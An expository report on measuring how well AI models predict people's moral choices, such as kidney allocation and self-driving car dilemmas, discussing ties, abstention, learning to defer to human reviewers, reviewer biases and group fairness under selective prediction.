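In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) recommend the measure that gives 57% here. They evaluate programs that score machine translations by checking whether the programs rank pairs of translations as human experts do. Experts often rate two translations equally, but most older measures ignore these ties or penalise programs for predicting them.

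Leaving out ties also makes a measure easy to manipulate. Rounding a program's scores coarsely creates ties on the hardest comparisons. When all the translations of a sentence tied, one common measure was undefined and the sentence dropped out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one program's scores coarsely, and its average correlation with the experts rose substantially. Dropping tied sentences also distorted a real competition. The program MaTESe had a higher correlation than Metric-X (0.281 versus 0.270), but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296.

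The same thing could happen in the 100-case example. If the model returned "undecided" on the 13 cases where it currently picks the wrong option, its agreement with people on cases where both decide would rise from 80% to 100%. Its accuracy over all cases would still be 57%, because people did make a choice in those 13 cases.

Some evaluations give partial credit instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts half an agreement when human votes on a question are evenly split. If the 20 picks on cases people left undecided each earned half a point, the model's score on its 85 picks would rise from 61% to 73%. Half a point is reasonable if people's votes are evenly split, but harder to justify when each person would rather not choose, since neither pick matches what they said.

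None of the four measures shows how well the model predicts human indecision, but precision and recall do. Precision is the share of the model's "undecided" responses that match human indecision, here 5/15 or 33%. Recall is the share of human indecision that the model predicts, here 5/25 or 20%. Both are poor, and the five matches could easily be luck, since returning "undecided" on 15 cases at random would produce 3.75 matches on average.

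Language models often have low recall on the "undecided" label because they rarely return it. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie and had trouble identifying the ties that people reported. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models choose a coin flip less often than people do. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that large differences in how often models use the tie label affect their measured agreement, even after a correction for chance. A report should therefore give the share of "undecided" labels for people and for each model.

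A model that can both abstain and predict indecision should record the two separately, because neither selective accuracy nor coverage can be calculated if both are recorded only as "undecided". Suppose that 9 of the 15 "undecided" responses were predictions of indecision, of which 4 were right, and the other 6 were abstentions. The model then answered 94 of the 100 cases and got 56 right, for a selective accuracy of 59.6% at 94% coverage.

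## How moral-preference models decide and abstain

A model can record abstentions separately from predictions of indecision only if its designers allow for both. Two early moral-preference models always pick an option, so they can neither abstain nor predict indecision. One chooses whom a self-driving car should spare, and the other breaks ties between kidney patients.

### Models that always choose

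Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which victims a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. For each person $i$, they fitted a list of weights $\beta_i$ on features such as the victims' age and number, so that

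$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then averaged everyone's weights and let the car choose the option with the highest score under the average. They proved that many common voting rules, including plurality and Borda count, would accept that option as a winner. But the rules agree because the averaged weights have already replaced the individual voters.

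Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose 80% of voters favour option A by a gap of 2 and 20% favour option B by the same gap. The average gap is 1.2 in A's favour, so the averaged model gives A a probability of 88%, although the voters would choose A only 79% of the time. A model that abstains only when this probability is below a threshold would therefore answer too many cases on which voters are divided.

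The kidney model is used more narrowly. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap those donors. Freedman and colleagues first find the largest possible number of transplants, then use their fitted scores only to choose among sets of swaps that reach this number. In simulations, the scores left the share of patients matched at about 62% but changed which patients were matched. The program matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Most of the change affected the patients who are already hardest to match, those with blood type O or a donor with type AB.

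These simulations test the effect of the scores, but not how well the scores predict new people's choices. They show that the program makes almost no use of how strongly people prefer one profile to another. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed. Evenly spaced scores put the same gap between the two patients in the opening example, over whom people split about 60 to 40, as between the top two profiles, over whom they split 81 to 19.

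Abstention can't be represented by giving two profiles the same score whenever the model would abstain on them, because these undecided pairs form a chain. With a threshold of 0.70, the five undecided pairs link six of the eight profiles, so all six would need the same score. Yet the fitted model predicts that 95% of choices would favour the highest-scoring of the six over the lowest-scoring.

Delphi, a 2021 language model that judges short descriptions of behaviour, extended this kind of prediction to everyday morality. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites it as a precedent for training language models on people's moral views. Like a forced choice between patients, a bare verdict on an action doesn't show how many people would disagree.

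### Offering language models a coin flip

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tests nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The 14 pairs of patients come from McElfresh and colleagues' survey. Nine pairs differ in only one feature (age, drinks per day or number of dependents), and five differ in two or more. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

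When the models had to pick a patient, they mostly sided with the human majority on age and drinking but not always on dependents. They were also more consistent than people, departing from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers, while people chose the less popular patient in 17.3%.

That comparison is between a crowd and repeated answers from one model. A single person is fairly consistent too. Even on divided pairs, Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual choice only 10% to 14% of the time. The researchers reply that a hospital would use one model many times, so its answers should reflect the range of human views. The more immediate problem for abstention is that Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer all 60 times on 13 of the 14 pairs. If the confidence score is the share of repeated answers that agree, all 13 pairs score 100%, and no threshold can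 separate them.

A model may give identical answers without having a stable preference. Describing patient B before patient A reversed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice on 5 of the 14 pairs. Asking the questions in a different order reversed Gemini 2.0 Flash's usual choice on 6. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same usual choices under every variation.

The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For two pairs of patients, six models favoured one patient at the default temperature and the other at both a lower and a higher temperature. Randomness alone can't easily explain why the preference reversed both when temperature was lowered and when it was raised, so the patients' descriptions may have differed between those runs.

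The models disagreed with people mostly on hard cases. On pairs where over 90% of people agreed, the models chose the same patient. On pairs that divided people, they often chose the less popular patient, giving more weight to years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list. In the opening example, people rank the young heavy drinker above the old light drinker, but five of the nine models reversed that order. Abstaining on divided pairs could therefore remove many mismatches, if a confidence score could identify those pairs.

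To see whether the models would decline to choose, the researchers added "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it in about 30% of answers in the original survey, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less often than people.

The researchers then replaced the coin flip with four other options:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
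- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin flip almost every time, but this is hardly evidence of moral hesitation, because much of their output was gibberish and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision.

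Each model was prompted to choose which patient should get the kidney, not to predict what people would choose. The low rate of coin flips therefore shows that the models' own choices are a poor substitute for a survey in which people may decline to choose, but not that the models are bad at predicting human indecision.

### When "depends" is an option

Language models are sometimes less decisive. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare two abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends." The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Some of them belong to the same families as the models that hardly ever chose to flip a coin when deciding which patient should get a kidney. Choosing between abstract values is a different task from choosing between patients, so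 how often a model declines to choose may depend heavily on the question.

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether the values a model endorses match the ones it acts on. They ranked 16 values by the model's abstract comparisons and again by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
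| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model's choices can therefore seem consistent or inconsistent with its stated values, depending on which answers it is allowed to give. Mahajan and colleagues think neutral answers help in the abstract comparisons by filtering out weak preferences. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

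The rankings leave out neutral answers, so each correlation, like selective accuracy, should be reported with its coverage. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, fewer than the minimum of 15 needed to connect all 16 values in one ranking.

The correlation may have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 because the neutral options removed weak comparisons, or because they changed the answers on the comparisons that remained. To tell which, one could delete from the original forced answers the pairs on which the model chose neutral when allowed, then recalculate the correlation. If it rises just as much, the gain comes from removing weak comparisons.

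The number of options affects a model's choices even when none of them is neutral. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with GPT-4o's help, each with six possible actions representing different moral concerns. They asked models to accept or reject a single action, or to choose among two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose actions representing sanctity from a longer list, but accepted them comparatively often when they appeared alone. Llama 3 70B often chose actions based on authority from the six, but rejected them when they appeared alone.

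Someone can, without being inconsistent, find an action acceptable and still prefer another, or choose the least bad of six actions and then reject it when "no" is available. Jotautaitė and colleagues treat both patterns as inconsistency. A forced choice doesn't show whether the chosen option is good or only the least bad. GPT-4o was the most consistent model, but it also wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, so the test may have favoured it.

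### When the preferences don't determine an answer

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so it is hard to judge when a model should have abstained. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model other people's preferences and asking what follows from them. If someone prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then they prefer $a$ to $c$. If they prefer $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, their preference between $b$ and $c$ is unknown, and the correct response is to say so.

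The models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. Their accuracy was much lower on questions without a determined answer, and close to zero in several settings. They often answered these questions by making an assumption. When asked to compare two bundles of items, they nearly always preferred the bundle with the best single item, even if it had only one item and the other had 20. They rarely stated this assumption.

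When only some pairs of items had a known order, Claude and Gemini often chose an option even though the preferences didn't determine one, sometimes by counting how many other items each option beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B were better at recognising these cases, but they also returned "unknown" when a chain of preferences settled the answer. Measuring accuracy only on undetermined questions would therefore overstate how well GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B perform.

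Hosseini and colleagues also changed the prompt. Adding "if known" to the question helped on some tasks, and making the question multiple choice with the option "there is not enough information to decide" usually helped more. But Claude sometimes chose that option even when the preferences determined an answer. Offering a way to abstain can therefore improve the detection of unanswerable questions while lowering coverage on answerable ones, and a test needs both kinds of question to measure both effects.

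The problem also affects preference models that abstain, because their rankings can be incomplete. If a hospital asked a language model to summarise such a ranking, the language model might fill in the missing order without anyone noticing.

### Training on people's decisions

Designers can also train a language model on people's answers, including their coin flips, instead of relying on a prompt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* does this with data from McElfresh and colleagues' second study, in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers used each person's first 30 answers for training (3,960 in total) and the last 10 for testing (1,320). They fine-tuned four open models with low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same data.

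| Model | Forced choices, before and after | Coin flip allowed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3%, 69.3% | 40.9%, 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9%, 73.6% | 45.9%, 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0%, 76.7% | 45.2%, 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1%, 72.1% | 41.4%, 56.4% |
| Small neural network | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Training raised every language model's accuracy, by 15 to 19 percentage points on forced choices and 13 to 21 with the coin flip. The best of them did about as well as the two simple models. With 1,320 test answers, each accuracy has a margin of error of at least two points, so the small differences among the top three mean little. A 14-billion-parameter language model seems to have no advantage over the simple models when the only information is two patients' age, drinking and dependents.

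The fine-tuned models did start to return "Flip a coin", but often on the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice, so precision was below 40%. They missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made, so recall was below 25%. If people flip on 30% of cases, as in the earlier survey, a model that flipped at random would have a precision of 30%.

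The researchers see this as a failure to learn people's more subtle preferences, but part of it may come from the task. The prompt described the patients but not the person responding, so the model had to predict the same response for everyone who saw a given pair. Suppose 45% of people would choose A, 25% would choose B and 30% would flip a coin. The most accurate prediction is A, which misses every coin flip. A model could therefore estimate the share of undecided people exactly and still have zero recall for them.

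A separate test on individuals supports this explanation. The researchers fitted simple models to 20 of one person's answers and tested them on the other 20.

| Simple model | Forced choices: everyone's data, one person's data | Coin flip allowed: everyone's data, one person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.6%, 76.6% | 64.4%, 71.1% |
| Small neural network | 76.6%, 82.4% | 66.6%, 76.1% |

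When coin flips were allowed, models trained on one person's answers did 7 to 10 points better, even though they learned from only 20 answers. On forced choices, the tree gained nothing and the network gained 6 points. This suggests that people differ a lot in how often they flip a coin, and 26 of the 132 never did. The two tests split the answers differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

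Showing a language model the same 20 answers in its prompt worked much less well. On forced choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 58.5% to 64.2%, but GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 57.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 59.9% to 54.4%. Methods like Simulated Annotators, which prompt a model with one person's choices, may therefore improve a confidence score without predicting that person any better.

The neural network's 76.1% accuracy can be consistent with the result from McElfresh and colleagues' network, which was also trained on 20 answers per person but gave new answers a typical probability (the geometric mean) of only 32%. If a model is right and nearly certain on 76% of answers, but gives the correct response a probability of 1% on the rest, its typical probability is about 33%. Such a model is badly overconfident, and its confidence scores would need recalibrating before use with Chow's rule.

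### The experiment that would give a curve

None of these accuracies shows what abstention would achieve. Qwen-3-14B's 76.7% is its accuracy at 100% coverage, since it picks a patient in every case. If it answered only 70% of cases, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.7% to 100%, depending on how well its confidence scores identify errors.

The 65.8% accuracy with coin flips allowed is also a single point, because there is no threshold to vary, whether a coin flip counts as a prediction or an abstention. It can't form a curve with the 76.7% accuracy either, because the model had three possible labels for the 65.8% and only two for the 76.7%. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by letting the model abstain.

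Drawing a curve would require each model's probabilities for every test case, not just its answers. The existing data would be enough for a first version.

| Part of the experiment | Specification |
|---|---|
| Data | The 132 people in six groups of 22: four for training, one for setting thresholds and one for testing, with each group taking a turn as the test group |
| Labels | A and B in one run; A, B and "Flip a coin" in another |
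| Confidence scores | The largest response probability, averaged over both orders of the patients; agreement across reworded prompts; disagreement among five separately trained copies |
| Thresholds | Every value for the full curve; values chosen on the threshold group for 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% coverage |
| Baselines | Random abstention, perfect ordering, and the decision tree and neural network with their own probabilities |
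| Results | Right, wrong and undecided cases at each threshold; AUGRC; accuracy and coverage for each person; intervals from resampling people |

Dividing the data by person tests whether the model can predict people it hasn't seen. The original study trained and tested on the same people, which is reasonable if the model will serve only them. Rotating which people are held out would also allow testing on all 5,280 answers. At 70% coverage, the model would predict 3,696 of them. At about 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points if the answers were independent, but somewhat larger in practice because each person supplies 40 answers.

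The simple models are important baselines. If the neural network's curve is as good as the language model's, there is little reason to use the larger, less transparent model. The study's decision tree has at most 16 end points, and therefore at most 16 different confidence scores, so it can't produce a smooth curve. So few groups may still be useful if officials want to inspect the rule.

The three-label run should count a predicted coin flip as an answer, and check whether its predicted probability matches how often people flip.

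A further test would use the predicted probability that people would choose to flip a coin as a confidence score for forced choices, with the model abstaining where it expects people to be undecided. This may not raise accuracy, since coin flips in McElfresh and colleagues' first study were unrelated to how strongly people agreed when they had to choose. A designer might still want the model to abstain in these cases out of respect for people's reluctance to choose, and the test would show how much this would reduce coverage.

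The existing data can't show how close a model is to the agreement ceiling, because each person judged a different random set of pairs. A new survey could bound the random-person ceiling by giving every pair to at least two people, and the named-person ceiling by asking some people the same questions twice.

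## What happens to the cases left undecided

A risk-coverage curve for the kidney models would show how often they match people's choices on the pairs they answer. The patients in the other pairs still need a decision, and whoever makes it can also be wrong. Abstaining improves overall accuracy only if those decisions are better than the models' would have been.

### The accuracy of the whole procedure

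Suppose a model answers a share $c$ of cases with selective accuracy $a_c$, and a reviewer decides the rest. Let $h$ be the reviewer's accuracy on the referred cases. Every case goes to either the model or the reviewer, so the overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,a_c + (1-c)\,h.$$

If the model answered every case, its accuracy on the referred cases, $u$, would replace $h$ in the formula. Referral therefore changes overall accuracy by $(1-c)(h-u)$, which is positive only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases.

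In the ten-case example at 70% coverage, the model gets six of its seven answers right, so $A = 0.6 + 0.3h$. Full automation has an accuracy of 0.7, so referral is more accurate if the reviewer is right on more than one third of the three remaining cases. This threshold is lower than the 50% expected from a coin flip only because the model happened to get two of the three wrong. If its confidence scores are accurate, the model should get 58% of such cases right in the long run, and the reviewer would have to do better than that.

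Referrals also take up the reviewer's time. If each referral carries a penalty of $t$ for that time, on a scale where an error carries a penalty of 1, the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule becomes $d(x) = 1 - h(x) + t$, where $h(x)$ is the reviewer's chance of being right on case $x$. With $t = 0.05$, the penalty for abstaining is 0.15 if the reviewer is 90% reliable and 0.45 if 60% reliable.

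A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor estimate of $h$. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. Individuals got 43.5% of the test questions right, and majority votes got 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, people got only 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%. Handing these questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by 9 points, although both of the overall human scores were higher than the model's 37.7%. The low-confidence set contained more of the tasks that people find hard, but this explains only about four points of the drop in human accuracy.

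Sending questions to people when the model's confidence was low raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

Referring a case to a human reviewer can lower agreement with the label when people's preferences are divided. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a pair, and the label is a randomly drawn person's choice. A model that picks the majority's option matches the label 60% of the time. A reviewer drawn from the same population, who decides by their own moral view, matches it only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. No reviewer can beat the model by this measure without knowing something about the person who supplied the label. Referral can raise agreement if the case goes back to the person whose preference counts, since even on divided kidney pairs a person's own answers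 match each other about three times in four. Otherwise, referring divided pairs has to be justified by something other than agreement.

### Training a model around its reviewer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account during training. The training loss is the model's loss on the cases it answers plus the reviewer's loss on the cases it refers. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty. In their example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

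The tests used simulated reviewers and two datasets: records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending, and health insurance data. In one test, 30% of the reviewer's decisions on defendants younger than average were randomly reversed. The model learned to refer fewer young defendants and more older ones, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

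Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that, if only errors matter, the best rule is to refer a case when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. To learn this rule, they give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels. If $p_y$ is the probability it gives the correct label and $p_\perp$ the probability it gives "defer", the training loss on a case is

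$$-\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{reviewer is right}]\,\ln p_\perp.$$

The second term rewards deferral only on cases that the reviewer gets right. Let $\eta_j$ be the true probability of label $j$. The loss is lowest when

$$p_j = \frac{\eta_j}{1+h(x)}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{h(x)}{1+h(x)},$$

so "defer" is the largest output exactly when $h(x)$ exceeds every $\eta_j$. Suppose people choose A with probability 0.7, and the reviewer predicts their choice correctly 80% of the time. The outputs are then 0.39 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.44 for "defer", and the model refers the case. With a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model answers A.

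One of their tests used small photographs that many people had labelled. They simulated a reviewer by drawing one person's label at random for each photograph. The last column applies the formula for overall accuracy to the other columns.

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Overall accuracy | Implied reviewer accuracy on referred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 93% |
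| Learning to defer, trained in two steps | 60.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 93% |
| Comparing two separate confidence scores | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Reviewer alone | 0% | – | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Learning to defer beat the reviewer alone by about one point, while comparing separate confidence scores did no better. Reporting only the 99.2% would be misleading, because the whole procedure made errors on 3.7% of the photographs. The referred photographs were also harder for the reviewer than average.

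Training the model and the referral rule together can help when data are scarce, because training can focus on the cases the reviewer finds difficult. In another test, with 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten categories perfectly, learning to defer reached 70.1% overall accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate confidence scores. Joint training requires records of the reviewer's decisions, and a hospital would need new ones if it changed reviewers. Both studies also assume that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases they receive, or on whether they know the model abstained.

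### How real reviewers respond

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide the cases a model refers to them as they would without a model. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Each clinician first judged three cases alone, then six with a model. Half saw all the model's predictions. For the other half, the model withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

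On the conditions where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Those who saw the predictions were right only 50% of the time, which suggests that they relied on the model too much. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians then missed needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked alone, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. This happened even though they had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction could mean the condition was present or absent.

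Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their selection was more accurate than any real model's would be. A real confidence score would let some wrong predictions through. Clinicians always saw the cases without a model first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the change from their own baseline, but not for the difference between the two randomised groups.

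The mix of referred cases can affect reviewers too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and analysed the answers of 226 participants. Some saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw 90% of one type. When most galaxies were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. People were also less accurate on the other type when it was common than when it was rare. Participants may have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a run of identical answers. In the unbalanced groups, the longer the run, the more often people were wrong when they switched to the other answer.

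The mix of cases had no statistically significant overall effect, but a reviewer makes most of their decisions on the more common type of case. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of referred cases may be uneven. A committee that mostly received kidney pairs in which the younger patient drank more might need the same warning.

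Each extra referral can lower a reviewer's accuracy on the other cases. Suppose a reviewer gets 80% of 30 cases right, but only 77% when the number rises to 33. The three extra cases add about 1.4 correct decisions, slightly fewer than the 1.5 expected from deciding those three by coin flip. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this with a referral rule that models the reviewer's accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with fatigue. The tests used simulated reviewers, so they can't show how quickly real ones tire.

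Another option is to show reviewers the model's suggestions. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on its low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions but seldom corrected bad ones. If a preference model shows reviewers a 60–40 split, they may likewise lean towards the majority instead of judging for themselves.

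Experts may do better if they can choose when to use a model. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The teams beat both the people and the agents alone. Players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. Teams most need a model's stated confidence when the person and the model disagree, but it was almost no help in those cases.

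Few of these results come from the people who would review real cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that many rely on members of the public or online workers and about a third use no real AI system. A hospital would have to test its own committee on cases its own model refers.

### Who benefits from abstention

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making the model less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this in datasets where a cue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. For instance, fluid around the lung is often treated with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid and no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

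| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy for the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
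| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. On MultiNLI, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when average coverage fell to 50%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In an account for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers report that the worst group never gained more than 10 points on the three datasets with mixed results, except at coverages too low for reliable estimates.

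The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues give every prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes predictions with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(z)$ is the share of a group's margins below $z$, the group's selective accuracy is

$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

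Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1. The larger group makes up 90% of cases and has an average margin of 1, and the smaller has an average of −0.3.

| | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with $\tau = 1$ | Coverage with $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Smaller group | 38% | 29% | 34% |
| Everyone | 80% | 91% | 50% |

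In the smaller group, most margins are negative, so the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for the normal distribution and other symmetric distributions with a common regularity property, a higher threshold raises accuracy for a group that starts at 50% or above and lowers it for a group that starts below 50%. In the earlier 95/60 example, which is an extreme case, abstention cut the model's agreement with the people who always dissented on easy cases from 30% to zero.

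A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind the others. To test for this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers at each threshold, but drew them at random regardless of group. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group.

Their remedy is to reduce the gap between groups before adding abstention. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to minimise the highest average loss of any group, instead of the average loss over everyone. The groups then had similar accuracies before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell. It roughly matched the random comparison, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data. For moral preferences, someone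 would also have to choose the groups in advance, and people with unusual moral views may not share an age, sex or income.

Another option is learning to defer, in which a model is trained to pass some cases to a reviewer. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for differences in error rates between groups, and their deferring models achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than models trained without taking the reviewer into account. But combining a classifier with a fair reviewer can still produce unfair results. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The rate for tweets in African-American English was higher by 0.226 with their classifier and by 0.03 with a simulated reviewer. When they combined the two by comparing confidence scores, the difference rose to 0.449. With a reviewer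 who made more errors on the other tweets, the combined difference was 0.151.

A model can also refer some kinds of case more often than others. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods of choosing which chest X-rays to refer, using a dataset in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods referred between 38% and 48% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung. This could help these patients if a specialist sees them promptly, or harm them if they wait longer for a less accurate decision.

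A report should give coverage as well as selective accuracy for each group. Two groups might both have 90% selective accuracy but coverages of 80% and 40%, so people in the second group have to wait for a reviewer three times as often. The reviewer's accuracy and the waiting time on each group's referred cases would show whether this harms the second group. With kidney pairs, "group" can mean either the people whose choices the model predicts or the patients it compares, and the report should cover both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that estimates for small groups can show disparities that are only noise, and proposes statistical tests suited to each group's size.

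### Should a model abstain when people are morally divided?

Accuracy gives little reason to refer a 60–40 pair to a person who is no better at predicting the label. A moral argument for doing so might run as follows:

1. People remain divided on some cases even after thinking about them.
2. If a model settles such a case by predicting the majority's choice, it overrules a large minority without giving them a reason.
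3. Decisions that overrule many people on a moral question should come from someone who can give reasons and answer for the result.
4. Such a person or body is available and can decide in time.
5. The model should therefore abstain and refer the case.

The first premise has some support. On the pair that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants 53 to 47, individuals mostly repeated their own choices over two weeks. But each person judged the patients alone, and discussion might have brought them closer together. Elections also overrule large minorities, which could count against the second premise. But voters know they are taking part in a binding decision, unlike people answering an online survey about imaginary patients.

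The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Someone who cares only about how often decisions match people's preferences will reject it, since the model does at least as well as a random reviewer, but someone who thinks a patient is owed an explanation will accept it, even if decisions then match preferences less often. More data on preferences wouldn't settle this dispute.

One objection is that nobody can abstain. Madras and colleagues note that someone must eventually decide every case, and that a delay can decide one. If a kidney goes to the patient who has waited longest whenever the committee fails to meet, abstaining on a pair of patients amounts to choosing the one who has waited longer. This objection defeats the argument wherever the fourth premise is false, but the argument survives where a committee can meet in time, because it concerns who should decide, not whether to decide.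 The hospital still has to set a deadline and choose the default openly, since some cases will reach the deadline undecided.

Another objection is that a coin flip may be fairer than a tired reviewer, because it gives both patients the same chance and can't be prejudiced. It would also lose little agreement. When people split 60–40 between two patients, a coin flip matches a random person's choice 50% of the time, and a random reviewer matches it 52% of the time. Sending the case to a randomly chosen person who follows their own view is already a lottery, with a 60% chance for one patient and 40% for the other. A reviewer is worth having only if they add something, such as medical facts the model lacked or reasons they can defend. A reviewer is clearly better if the model abstained because a patient has a disease that no survey question mentioned. When everyone has the same facts and people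 still disagree, the case for a lottery is strong, and many of McElfresh and colleagues' participants chose a lottery when they could.

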